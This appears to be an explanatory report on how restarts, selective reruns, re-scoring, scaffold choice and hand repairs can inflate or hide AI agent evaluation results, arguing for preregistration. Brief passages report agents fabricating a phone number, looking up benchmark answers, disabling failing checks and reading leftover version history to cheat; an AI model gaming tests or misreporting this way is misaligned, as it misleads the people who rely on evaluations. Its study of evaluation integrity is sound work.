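# Goalpost shifting by developers in AI agent evaluations, and the case for preregistration

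## How agents are evaluated and what can be changed along the way

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Developers and outside testers find out what agents can do by giving them tasks and scoring the results. Customers use the scores to choose products, and companies and governments use them to judge whether a model is safe to release.

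The people who run such a test can usually see how the agent is doing during the test. They can rewrite its instructions, restart it, fix something for it, give it another week, or decide that a partial result is good enough. Many of these changes are sensible, but others turn a failure into a reported success or make a dangerous ability look absent. A reader who sees only the final number can't tell which kind of change was made.

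### One task, from setup to score

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the bureaucracy than the code. Publishing an app requires signing certificates, a privacy policy at a public web address, compliance questionnaires, and a review by Apple that often takes days.

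The team ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside a scaffold called OpenClaw. A scaffold, which many sources call a "harness", is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so changing the scaffold changes what is being tested. The team also gave the agent a virtual Mac and accounts with GitHub, Gmail and Apple's developer programme. All this took about eight hours of human work and $50.

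The team then set the success criterion, under which an attempt counted as a success if the app ended up published. As a secondary measure, it counted interventions, meaning anything a person does during an attempt that changes what the agent can see, do or achieve. It separated unavoidable interventions from those that reflected a weakness of the agent. The team then made two pilot runs, also called dry runs, to find faults in the setup. It stopped both before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

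Then the team started the run that counted, a run being one attempt by an agent at a task, from start to stop. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on checking the review queue. People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules or an infrastructure fault, including a crash of OpenClaw's background process. The fifth happened because the agent could not find login details it already had. The reported result was therefore a published app with one avoidable intervention.

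The team also kept a full log of the agent's inputs, actions and outputs. They found in the log that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which nobody would have learned from the outcome alone.

Even in this carefully reported case, the headline result depends on how Kapoor and colleagues classified the crash. They blamed it on infrastructure rather than the agent, and called this a judgment call. If they had blamed the agent, they would have reported two avoidable interventions.

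Most evaluations are larger and more automated than this. A tester runs the agent several times on each of many tasks, and a program or a second model grades the results. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent must find a string of text hidden in a target computer system and is scored on whether it finds it.

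Before the scored runs, testers do elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools, training or budget to try to bring out what a model can do. If they do too little, the score reflects a clumsy setup. But if they tune the setup on the same tasks they later score, the result will overstate the model's ability, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

### What a developer can change after seeing results

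Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists about thirty choices that a researcher can adjust until the desired result appears. The list is for behavioural experiments, in which researchers put models through economic games and psychological tasks, but most of it carries over to capability tests. Long agent runs add repairs by hand. For a developer who tests an agent, the main items are these:

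| What changes | How it can move the result |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | New tools or a better memory remove the obstacle that stopped the agent. |
| Prompt | The new wording contains a hint that the tester learned from the failed run. |
| Model version | The tester swaps in another version after a poor first result. |
| Budget | More tokens, money or tool calls let the agent go on trying. |
| Deadline | A run that had failed on Friday becomes a success on Monday. |
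| Restarts | The tester abandons a bad run and begins again, from scratch or from a point saved before the mistake. |
| Repairs by hand | A person fixes a file, finds a password or points out an error. |
| Exclusion of runs | The tester drops failures as technical faults but keeps successes that had the same faults. |
| Scoring rule | The tester loosens or tightens the criterion after reading the outputs. |
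| Choice of what to report | The tester publishes the best task, metric or model and leaves out the rest. |

Vaccaro argues that this matters so much with AI because of cost. Human participants are expensive, which discourages researchers from trying every version of an experiment. Running another configuration of a language-model experiment takes seconds and costs cents, and the discarded configurations don't appear in the published paper. Long agent runs are a partial exception. Few teams would repeat a ten-day, $1,000 run thirty times, so they are probably more tempted to rescue the run in progress.

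### When a change is goalpost shifting

An outcome-dependent change is a change to an evaluation that someone makes because of results they have already seen. It becomes goalpost shifting when it affects the conditions or the success criterion and the developer reports the result as if the test had been that way from the start. Suppose Apple had rejected the breathing app, and the researchers had then announced that their agent could "build and submit" an iPhone app, without mentioning publication. The claim would have been true, but readers would have thought the agent had passed a test it failed. It would have been fine to write that they aimed for publication and got as far as submission.

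Debugging also changes a test in response to results, often rightly. Some failures are spurious because a bug, a refusal or an easily fixed fault caused them rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic gives an example from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the computations in scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some of the results were impossible to reproduce exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less constrained scaffold, the model scored 95%.

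It would be unreasonable to insist on the 42%, but the new scaffold was introduced at the same time as the repairs, so the two figures don't show how much of the rise came from each. Debugging can also introduce a bias that honest people easily miss. Testers look for a broken grader when a score is disappointing, but may not when it is pleasing. If they look for faults only among the failures, the total will be too high even if every fix is correct.

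Disclosure is the main remedy on offer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, tells evaluators to record what they changed, why, and how the result moved, to label debugging runs as such, and to tune on different items from those they score. (The guidance leaves agent tests to other documents but notes that many of its practices apply to them.)

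Companies can also disclose changes to the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which ties the company's safeguards to dangerous-capability thresholds, has a public change log. The May 2026 entry records a revised threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A logged change may still be convenient for the company, but outsiders can compare the old wording with the new and argue about it.

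Cheating by the agent is a different problem from goalpost shifting, because the agent distorts the result and the developer may not know. The International Network's examples include agents that look up benchmark answers online or disable the checks that their code fails. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left over from earlier runs. The two problems overlap when a developer discovers the cheating and must decide whether to discard those runs. That decision is an outcome-dependent change, and the write-up should report it.

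### Four kinds of claim

How much harm a change does depends on what the developer goes on to claim.

A possibility claim holds that an agent can do a task at least once under some conditions. Restarts do not refute it, because a success after many restarts is still a success. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which testers call pass@*k*. An agent with a 5% chance of success per run has about a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty runs. Kapoor and colleagues defend using single, expensive runs in this way, as early warning of what may soon be common, but concede that one success indicates little about a typical attempt. Repairing the agent's work by hand undermines a possibility claim if the repair supplies the hard step, and so does relaxing the success criterion until the output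 fits.

A rate claim states how often an agent succeeds under given conditions, and restarts can inflate it. If an agent succeeds in 30% of its runs, and the tester gives every failed run a second try without disclosing it and records only the final result, the apparent rate is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Every recorded success happened, but it is false to say that the agent succeeds half the time. Excluding failed runs also inflates the rate. An agent with four successes in ten runs has a 40% success rate, which rises to 50% if two of the failures are dropped. For users who need reliability, the chance that every one of several runs succeeds matters more. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate will pass three runs in a row only about 42% of the time.

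The main risk in claiming that one agent or model does better than another is unequal treatment. If two agents each solve 30% of tasks, and a team gives only its own agent a second try at failed tasks, that agent would score 51% and the other 30%. Giving one agent a larger budget, or tuning the prompt for only one model, can also create a false difference. Identical treatment doesn't fully solve the problem, because a prompt that suits one model may severely hurt another's performance. The International Network therefore wants grading to always be the same, but lets prompts and settings vary with the purpose of the test. Even carefully conducted single runs can't support a ranking, because, as Kapoor and colleagues warn, the variation between runs of one agent can exceed the difference between agents.

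A rule-out claim says that a model lacks a capability, usually a dangerous one. Much of the above applies in reverse to such a claim, because a single genuine success refutes it, however many restarts came before. Developers can undermine the claim by setting a small budget or a tight deadline, scoring refusals as inability, excluding a successful run as an anomaly, or no longer working on the setup once the score is reassuringly low. Repairing a spurious failure makes a rule-out claim *more* trustworthy. Using few runs also weakens the claim, because an agent that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

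An evaluation can also miss a capability that an untried prompt might have revealed, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that readers treat dangerous-capability results as lower bounds. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

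### Two incentives

Developers who launch a product gain from high scores. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies that test their own models have commercial reasons to deploy them, and so design tests to confirm that a model is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible.

On a test for dangerous capabilities, the same developer gains from a low score, because a high one can lead to restrictions on the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the "High" threshold before deploying it, and to have safeguards even during development for a model that reaches "Critical".

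OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of the expense and delay that can follow a worrying evaluation result. In August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It reported "great cost and delays" from the tighter security and estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Because the incident and the Astra result came at the same time, the effect of the result alone can't be determined.

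None of this proves that anyone has deliberately manipulated a test. OpenAI had good reason to prefer a lower reading for Astra, and it announced the high one anyway. But given the incentives, even an honest tester is likely to be tempted to stop looking after a good score before a launch, or after a low score on a test for dangerous abilities. Outside testing reduces that pressure, and the AI Security Institute lists the absence of real or perceived conflicts of interest as one of the benefits of such testing.

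### Preregistration

Another approach is preregistration, a time-stamped record of questions, methods and success criteria that researchers make before they know the results. Medicine and psychology adopted it long before AI research did, and the International Network calls it best practice for AI evaluations. A strict example is *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), a study of how researchers can get the result they want by switching between models and settings. In March 2026, the researchers registered their datasets, eleven configurations, exclusion rules, thresholds and a rule for which future models would count. They then tested six models that had not existed when they registered the plan.

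A departure from such a plan is called a deviation. Vaccaro considers deviations acceptable when researchers disclose and justify them, and *Frontier Lag* (2026), a preregistered audit of academic AI evaluations, lists its own in a separate section. A plan can also specify changes in advance. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers commit to giving the model 500 more tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%. Following that rule changes the test in response to a result, but it isn't goalpost shifting, because anyone can look up the rule and its date.

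## How far restarts, re-scoring and repairs can move a result

Elementary probability is enough to show how far restarts, re-scoring and repairs can move a result. We can assume a true success rate for an imaginary agent and calculate the score a given way of testing would produce.

### Restarts

A developer who restarts an agent's failed runs up to four times and reports only the final outcome can raise its reported success rate from 20% to 67%. If the runs are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of at least one success. This is the pass@*k* formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, with *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 5.

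Real restarts usually help less than this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a real software problem. One of their agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single try. The formula predicts that it would solve 88% at least once in five tries, but it solved only 52.9%. The formula assumes that every task has the same chance of success, whereas this agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and restarts make little difference to either kind. It solved 15.5% of the tasks on all five tries, compared with the 0.5% expected if every task had the same chance. The correct procedure is to apply the formula to each task and then average the results, because applying it to the average success rate gives only an upper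 limit.

Testers who have several runs of a task can estimate pass@*k* by calculating the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain a success. If no run succeeded, this estimate is zero for every *k*, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the true chance need not be zero. This matters for dangerous capabilities because if an agent succeeds in 5% of its runs, someone who tries fifty times has a 92% chance of at least one success.

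Some testers restart an agent only when it reaches its limit on turns, wiping its context and letting it begin again. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a recurring practice in evaluations of open-source models. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt solves the task and *e* the chance that it runs out of turns. A second attempt happens with probability *e* and a third with probability *e*², so the chance of success within *K* attempts is *p*(1 + *e* + *e*² + … + *e*^(*K*−1)). With *p* at 40%, *e* at 20% and five restarts, the score rises from 40% to 50%. Restarting after every failure would have raised it to 95%. Selective restarts still favour slow agents, because an agent that runs out of turns gets another try and one that quickly gives a wrong answer doesn't.

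Pang and colleagues used such restarts themselves and published the scores with and without them. Their web-searching agent answered 54.5% of the questions in the BrowseComp benchmark on the first attempt, and 61.6% with up to four restarts. They list Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 59.2%, so their agent beats that score only with restarts.

### One-sided reruns and re-scoring

Suppose a company tests a model on ten dangerous tasks and has agreed that five successes will raise an alarm. If the model's true success rate is 50%, a single run has a 62% chance of producing five or more successes. This figure is the sum of the probabilities of each result from five to ten successes.

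If the company reruns only the failures and accepts a success on either try, each task has a 1 − 0.5² = 75% chance of counting as a success. If it reruns only the successes and requires both tries to succeed, the chance falls to 0.5² = 25%.

| What the company does | Chance that a task counts as a success | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Runs each task once | 50% | 62% |
| Reruns only the failures | 75% | 98% |
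| Reruns only the successes, and requires both tries to succeed | 25% | 8% |
| Reruns everything and counts all twenty runs, with the alarm at ten | 50% | 59% |

Selective rerunning can therefore inflate a measured capability or conceal it. If the ten tasks were ordinary office work and the model needed five successes to launch, rerunning the failures would let it pass 98% of the time. On the dangerous tasks, rerunning the successes would prevent an alarm 92% of the time. There are good reasons to check both kinds of result, since a failure may be spurious and a success may be a fluke or the result of cheating, but checking only one kind biases the score. Rerunning every task leaves the chance of an alarm roughly unchanged and makes the estimate more precise.

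For a safety test, rerunning the failures may be the better policy, since an attacker can also try twice. But the company should say that each task had two tries and not present 75% as the success rate of a single run.

Re-scoring can be one-sided in the same way. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, but the grader fails five of its correct answers and passes five incorrect ones. The errors cancel, so the score is still 50. A developer who rechecks only the failures will find the five correct answers and report 55, while one who rechecks only the passes will report 45.

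Moving the threshold by even one task can have a large effect. In the ten-task example, the model gets exactly five successes about 25% of the time. If the company responds to a score of exactly five by deciding that the alarm threshold should have been six, the overall chance of an alarm drops from 62% to 38%.

### Choosing the best scaffold

If ten equally good scaffolds, each with a true success rate of 50%, are each scored on 100 tasks, their scores will differ by luck. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations, or 7.7 points, above the true rate. The highest score will therefore be about 58%, and a developer who reports it will claim an improvement that doesn't exist.

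If all ten scaffolds face the same tasks, their errors will be partly correlated, and choosing the best one will raise the score by less. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the best would average about 55%. The number of tasks matters more. If errors are independent, choosing the best of ten adds about 19 points with 16 tasks per scaffold and about 5 points with 256.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026) measured it in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a preregistered study in which language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 items not used to choose versions. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Unlike in the imaginary procedure, they generated versions in sequence and reused the same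 items throughout, but the gap shrinks in the same way as the test grows.

A fresh test set removes the gain from luck. The winning scaffold's luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over to new ones, so its expected score there is 50%. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an example from a series of automatic scaffold edits. Three successive winners scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the procedure selected them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. New runs alone remove the luck that came from the agent's own randomness, and new tasks also remove the luck of having drawn tasks that suited the winner.

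Hu and Tang found that scoring on 64 fresh items removed the average bias from the reported improvement, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, as much as a typical improvement. The developer also has to use the fresh set only once. If the developer tries another scaffold after a disappointing score, the fresh set has become part of the selection.

Testing on new tasks removes gains that came from luck, but not gains from a flaw that the new tasks share with the old ones. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that automatically improve scaffolds. In 13 of 15 settings, the gain was smaller on new tasks than on the tasks used for the search, and in eight it was less than half as large. But one of the benchmarks, a multiple-choice mathematics test, often included an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result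 could be proved. Whenever that option appeared, in old or new questions, it was the right answer. One improved scaffold simply picked it. On the new questions, that scaffold scored 53 out of 53 where the option appeared and 22 out of 71 where it didn't.

Reporting only the best of several runs can mislead even when the scaffold stays the same. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the full set of tasks without changing anything. One agent averaged 23.9%, with single runs between 21.4% and 26.4%. Publishing its best run would have overstated its average by 2.5 points, about the size of many reported improvements. The team estimates that reliably detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes around nine runs of each agent.

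### Repairs by hand

Long tasks are easy to fail because every stage has to work. If a task has ten stages and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each one, its chance of completing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If a person does five of the stages, the agent only has to complete the other five, and its chance rises to about 33%.

That calculation assumes that the person chose the five stages in advance. Someone watching the run can do far better by waiting to see where the agent fails. If they can make one repair and save it for the first failure, the run succeeds as long as the agent fails at no more than one stage, which has a 38% chance. A single well-timed repair therefore raises the chance of success more than five planned ones. With two well-timed repairs the chance is 68%, and with five it is 99%. Nearly any agent of this quality would finish with five, so the outcome is almost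 useless as evidence about the agent.

Restarting from a saved point works almost as well, without anyone changing the agent's work. Allowing one complete restart of the ten-stage task raises the chance of success from 11% to 20%. But if the tester saves the state after each stage and allows one retry of any failed stage, each stage has a 96% chance of success and the whole task has a 66% chance. On average, the agent repeats fewer than two stages. A reader told only that the tester "resumed the run twice" would probably not guess that this could raise the chance of success from 11% to 66%.

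The stages of a task are rarely equally hard, and a repair raises the success rate most when it completes the hardest one. An agent that completes nine stages with 99% probability each and the tenth with 10% succeeds 9% of the time. If a person does the tenth stage, the success rate rises to 91%. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how much they helped.

### Optional stopping

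Psychologists had the same problems well before anyone tested AI agents. They commonly compare two groups and call the difference "significant" if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. So when there is no real difference, researchers should still get a significant result in about 5% of studies, which is called a false positive.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how quickly the false-positive rate rises when researchers make ordinary choices after looking at the data. They simulated 15,000 studies for each situation, using random data with no real effect, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant.

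| What the researcher is free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten people per group if the first twenty show nothing | 7.7% |
| Take account of gender in the analysis, or not | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

Adding people when the first batch shows nothing is called optional stopping, because the result decides when the study ends. Although more data are usually better, this practice makes false positives more likely. The difference between two groups fluctuates as the data come in, so each check gives it another chance to cross the significance threshold, and the researcher stops as soon as it does. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher who began with ten people per group, checked after each further person per group and gave up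 at fifty got a false positive 22% of the time.

To show how undisclosed choices can produce a false result, "False-Positive Psychology" reported a real experiment that "proved" that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger. The first account of the result mentioned only 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for the age of each student's father. The researchers had actually tested 34 students with three songs, asked roughly a dozen other questions, and checked the results after about every ten participants. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was not significant.

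A developer who compares a new scaffold with an old one and keeps adding tasks until the new one is ahead is letting the results decide when to stop. So is one who ends the test early because the score is already good. Simmons and colleagues want researchers to fix the stopping rule before they collect any data and to report it, though they don't much mind what the rule is.

### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a result can be suspect even after a single analysis, if the researcher would have done a different analysis had the data come out differently. For example, someone who expects men and women to react differently to a political question would have a good explanation for an effect found only in men, and also for one found only in women. Many researchers would truthfully say they did only one analysis, because they see one dataset, follow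 one sensible path, and never notice the other paths that would also have led to a success.

The same thing can happen in an agent test. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its runs, and a minor server fault occurs in 30% of runs without affecting the outcome. When a run fails and the log shows a fault, the tester reasonably blames the fault and restarts the run. When a run succeeds despite a fault, the tester has no reason to discard it. This discards 15% of all runs, all of them failures, and raises the success rate among the rest to 0.5 / 0.85, or 59%. The bias is present even if the tester does a single run and it succeeds, because a failure could have been discarded. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, avoids this bias by counting every system error as a failure, though this sometimes blames the agent for a fault it didn't cause.

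None of this requires bad faith. Gelman and Loken came to regret terms such as "fishing" and "p-hacking", because the terms suggest that a researcher tried one analysis after another until something worked. Researchers who know they didn't do that then conclude that they don't have the problem. Simmons and colleagues likewise blame the combination of ambiguous choices and a wish for a particular answer. In roughly thirty psychology articles, they found many different rules for discarding a reaction time as "too fast", all of them defensible. Vaccaro applies both arguments to experiments on language models, where 2,430 defensible versions of one experiment produced results ranging from a strong effect to its reverse.

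A researcher can also admit that different data would have led to a different analysis, but maintain that the result was still found in the data. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for this reply, but point out that the usual significance calculation no longer applies. In agent testing, the reply works for a claim that something can happen, but not for a claim about a rate or a comparison.

Where new data are easy to get, Gelman and Loken recommend exploring freely and then repeating the study under a plan fixed in advance. They cite a team that found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perception, then repeated the experiment with a new sample before publishing. The repeat did not find the link, though it had a better than 99% chance of doing so if the first estimate was right. Testing a chosen scaffold on a fresh test set applies the same remedy, and for most agent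 tests new runs are easier to get than new volunteers.

### What arithmetic cannot show

These figures measure how much a result would be distorted if a developer reran only the failures or repaired two stages, but not how many developers do so. Readers can't work that out from a published score either. A score of 67% could come from an agent that solves 67% of tasks with one try each, or from one that has a 20% chance of success per try and gets up to five tries at each of a set of equally hard tasks.

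Evidence of how often developers move the goalposts has to come from elsewhere, and the evidence from psychology is suggestive at best. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted that they had looked at their results before deciding when to stop collecting data. The survey covered psychologists and researchers in neighbouring fields around 2011, and AI developers may behave better or worse. Pang and colleagues call restarts at the turn limit a recurring practice but give no count. To measure the frequency, someone has to look at logs and published claims, or ask the people who ran the tests.

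## Experiments that vary the scaffold, prompt or scoring rule

Several research teams have deliberately changed a test's setup and measured how much the results changed. Vaccaro found the widest spread, using the 2,430 versions of one experiment mentioned in the last section. The experiment tests for anchoring, the tendency to let a recently seen number influence an estimate. For example, people who first consider whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres tend to estimate a greater length than people who first consider whether it is longer than 500.

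Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions that come before the question), three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for handling outliers, giving 2,430 combinations. For each one, Vaccaro calculated an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if estimates move towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

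A researcher could therefore report that language models show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and have data to support any of these conclusions. Testing several models protects against this less than one might expect, because a researcher could truthfully write that three models from different families all show the effect after picking those models and the prompts from a much larger set in which most combinations give a different answer.

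The two ends of the range exaggerate how much a typical choice matters, though. The highest and lowest of 2,430 results would be some way apart by chance alone. The simulation also varies the model and the question along with the prompt, and the bias may really be stronger in some models or on some questions. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration. It measures a behaviour rather than the ability to do a task, and a prompt that shifts an estimate won't necessarily help an agent fix a software bug. To find out how much the setup affects ability, a tester has to keep the model the same and change what surrounds it.

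### Commercial scaffolds against simple ones

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, made such a comparison in February 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. It mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Some readers suspected that results from both scaffolds would understate what models can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into their own coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex.

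METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared the results with those it already had for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It used the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the results and repeats the calculation on each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it probably did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

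METR's checks for technical faults favoured the commercial scaffolds, which makes the tie more convincing. The researcher looked for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than the default scaffolds, and read those logs for faults. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and the researcher re-scored those runs. METR describes no matching search for faults that hurt the default scaffolds. On the other hand, METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does the reverse, so each commercial scaffold was compared with the stronger of METR's two scaffolds for that model.

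The token budget could also have distorted the comparison. METR gave 8 million tokens to Opus 4.5 and 16 million to GPT-5 in every scaffold. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving when its tokens ran out, so METR tried again with 32 million, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

A likelier explanation for the tie is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as it goes, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. On a task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code several times used most of them on a script that never printed the results. METR's researcher thinks that small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could make both scaffolds moderately better. So another scaffold might well beat METR's defaults, but Claude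 Code and Codex, as they stood, did not clearly do so on these tasks.

### Scaffolds built for one benchmark

Larger differences appear when one of the scaffolds was made for the test being run. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. Comparing these models had been hard because only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of them in the same scaffold.

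The team ran the same models on two benchmarks, using both a scaffold built for each benchmark and a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons on a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard. If the scaffolds were equally accurate and the comparisons independent, the specialised scaffold would win 11 or more about 0.3% of the time and 9 or more about 7% of the time, so the evidence is much stronger for the first benchmark. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

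The choice of scaffold can also change which model scores higher. On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, Claude models did better in a scaffold called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. A company could therefore favour either family through its choice of scaffold, while accurately saying that it tested every model in the same one.

Kapoor and colleagues also cite a ninefold cost difference on this benchmark. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, with accuracy only two percentage points apart. Because the two runs used different models as well as different scaffolds, we can't tell how much of the cost difference was due to the scaffold.

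Changing a single setting can raise or lower scores. The team compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21. A developer who tried both levels and reported the better result would often get a slightly higher score, partly by luck.

The team had planned a third comparison between specialised and general scaffolds on the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench Airline. After it had paid for the runs, an automated analysis of the logs showed that the specialised scaffold's worked examples included real test questions. The team dropped that scaffold and explained why. The change was outcome-dependent in that the results exposed the fault, but the reason for it would have been just as good if the scores had been low.

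Testers have more discretion over other faults. On three benchmarks, agents met at least one environmental obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Like the tester in the last section who blamed server faults, a tester could excuse all of these failures and so remove a large share of the total from the record.

### Scaffolds that change during a run

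In these comparisons, the scaffold stayed the same throughout each run. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when it changes during a run in *Continual Harness*, which is closer to what a developer does to rescue a long run. They automated a kind of editing that people had done by hand in the Gemini Plays Pokémon project.

Their scaffold has four parts that can change: the system prompt, a set of specialised helper agents, a library of reusable routines, and a memory. At regular intervals, the same model that plays the game checks the recent log for problems, such as walking in circles or making no progress on a goal. It then rewrites the four parts, and the game continues from the same point.

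The team compared the self-editing scaffold with two fixed ones in Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald. The minimal scaffold supplied only the screen image, a text map of the visible area, the buttons and a generic prompt. The expert scaffold had tools that people had built for the game, including a route finder, a damage calculator and a list of goals. The main measure was the number of button presses the agent needed to reach set milestones, with at least three runs per condition. The self-editing scaffold started from the minimal one and closed most of the efficiency gap with the expert one. The remaining gap was mainly in battle strategy and in gyms with a lot of dialogue.

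How much it helped depended on the model. These are typical results on a longer set of 31 milestones in Emerald:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Self-editing scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% of milestones for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 in one variant, with widely varying results in others |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13%, at similar or higher cost |

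The self-editing scaffold made the strongest model cheaper to run and the weakest model worse, so the gap between them widened from 78 percentage points to at least 87. Anyone who measured the scaffold's effect on only one model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

Karten and colleagues also started new games with a scaffold saved from a successful earlier run. On Red, agents that kept editing the saved scaffold were more efficient at every milestone than agents that started from scratch. The formula for repeated tries assumes that each try has the same chance of success, but an agent that restarts with its old notes and routines has a better chance the second time. A tester who reports a restart should therefore also report what the agent kept.

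The milestones and the four-part description of a scaffold come from the PokéAgent Challenge, an earlier benchmark that Karten also worked on. This description helps separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, because a tester can state which parts people wrote, which the model wrote, and which were absent. Karten and colleagues report that, in the challenge, leading models made almost no progress in such games without a scaffold designed for them. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% of Emerald's milestones with the minimal scaffold. Newer models may need less help, or the text map may provide most of the help they need. In either case, an effect measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

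People who make such edits by hand can't always predict what will work. *Research Notes*, an anonymous account from around April 2025 of running three models on Pokémon Red, describes prompts and tools that the writer changed while watching the games. Colouring the squares the agent had already visited barely helped until the writer added a sentence recommending them for a "depth-first search", a systematic way to explore a maze. Giving the models a notepad for drawing maps probably did more harm than good. The writer also told the models exactly when to label doors and staircases, then asked readers whether this was "fair". These are anecdotes, since nobody ran the games with and without each change, but they show someone deciding how much help was legitimate after seeing where the models got stuck.

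### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The largest scaffold effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

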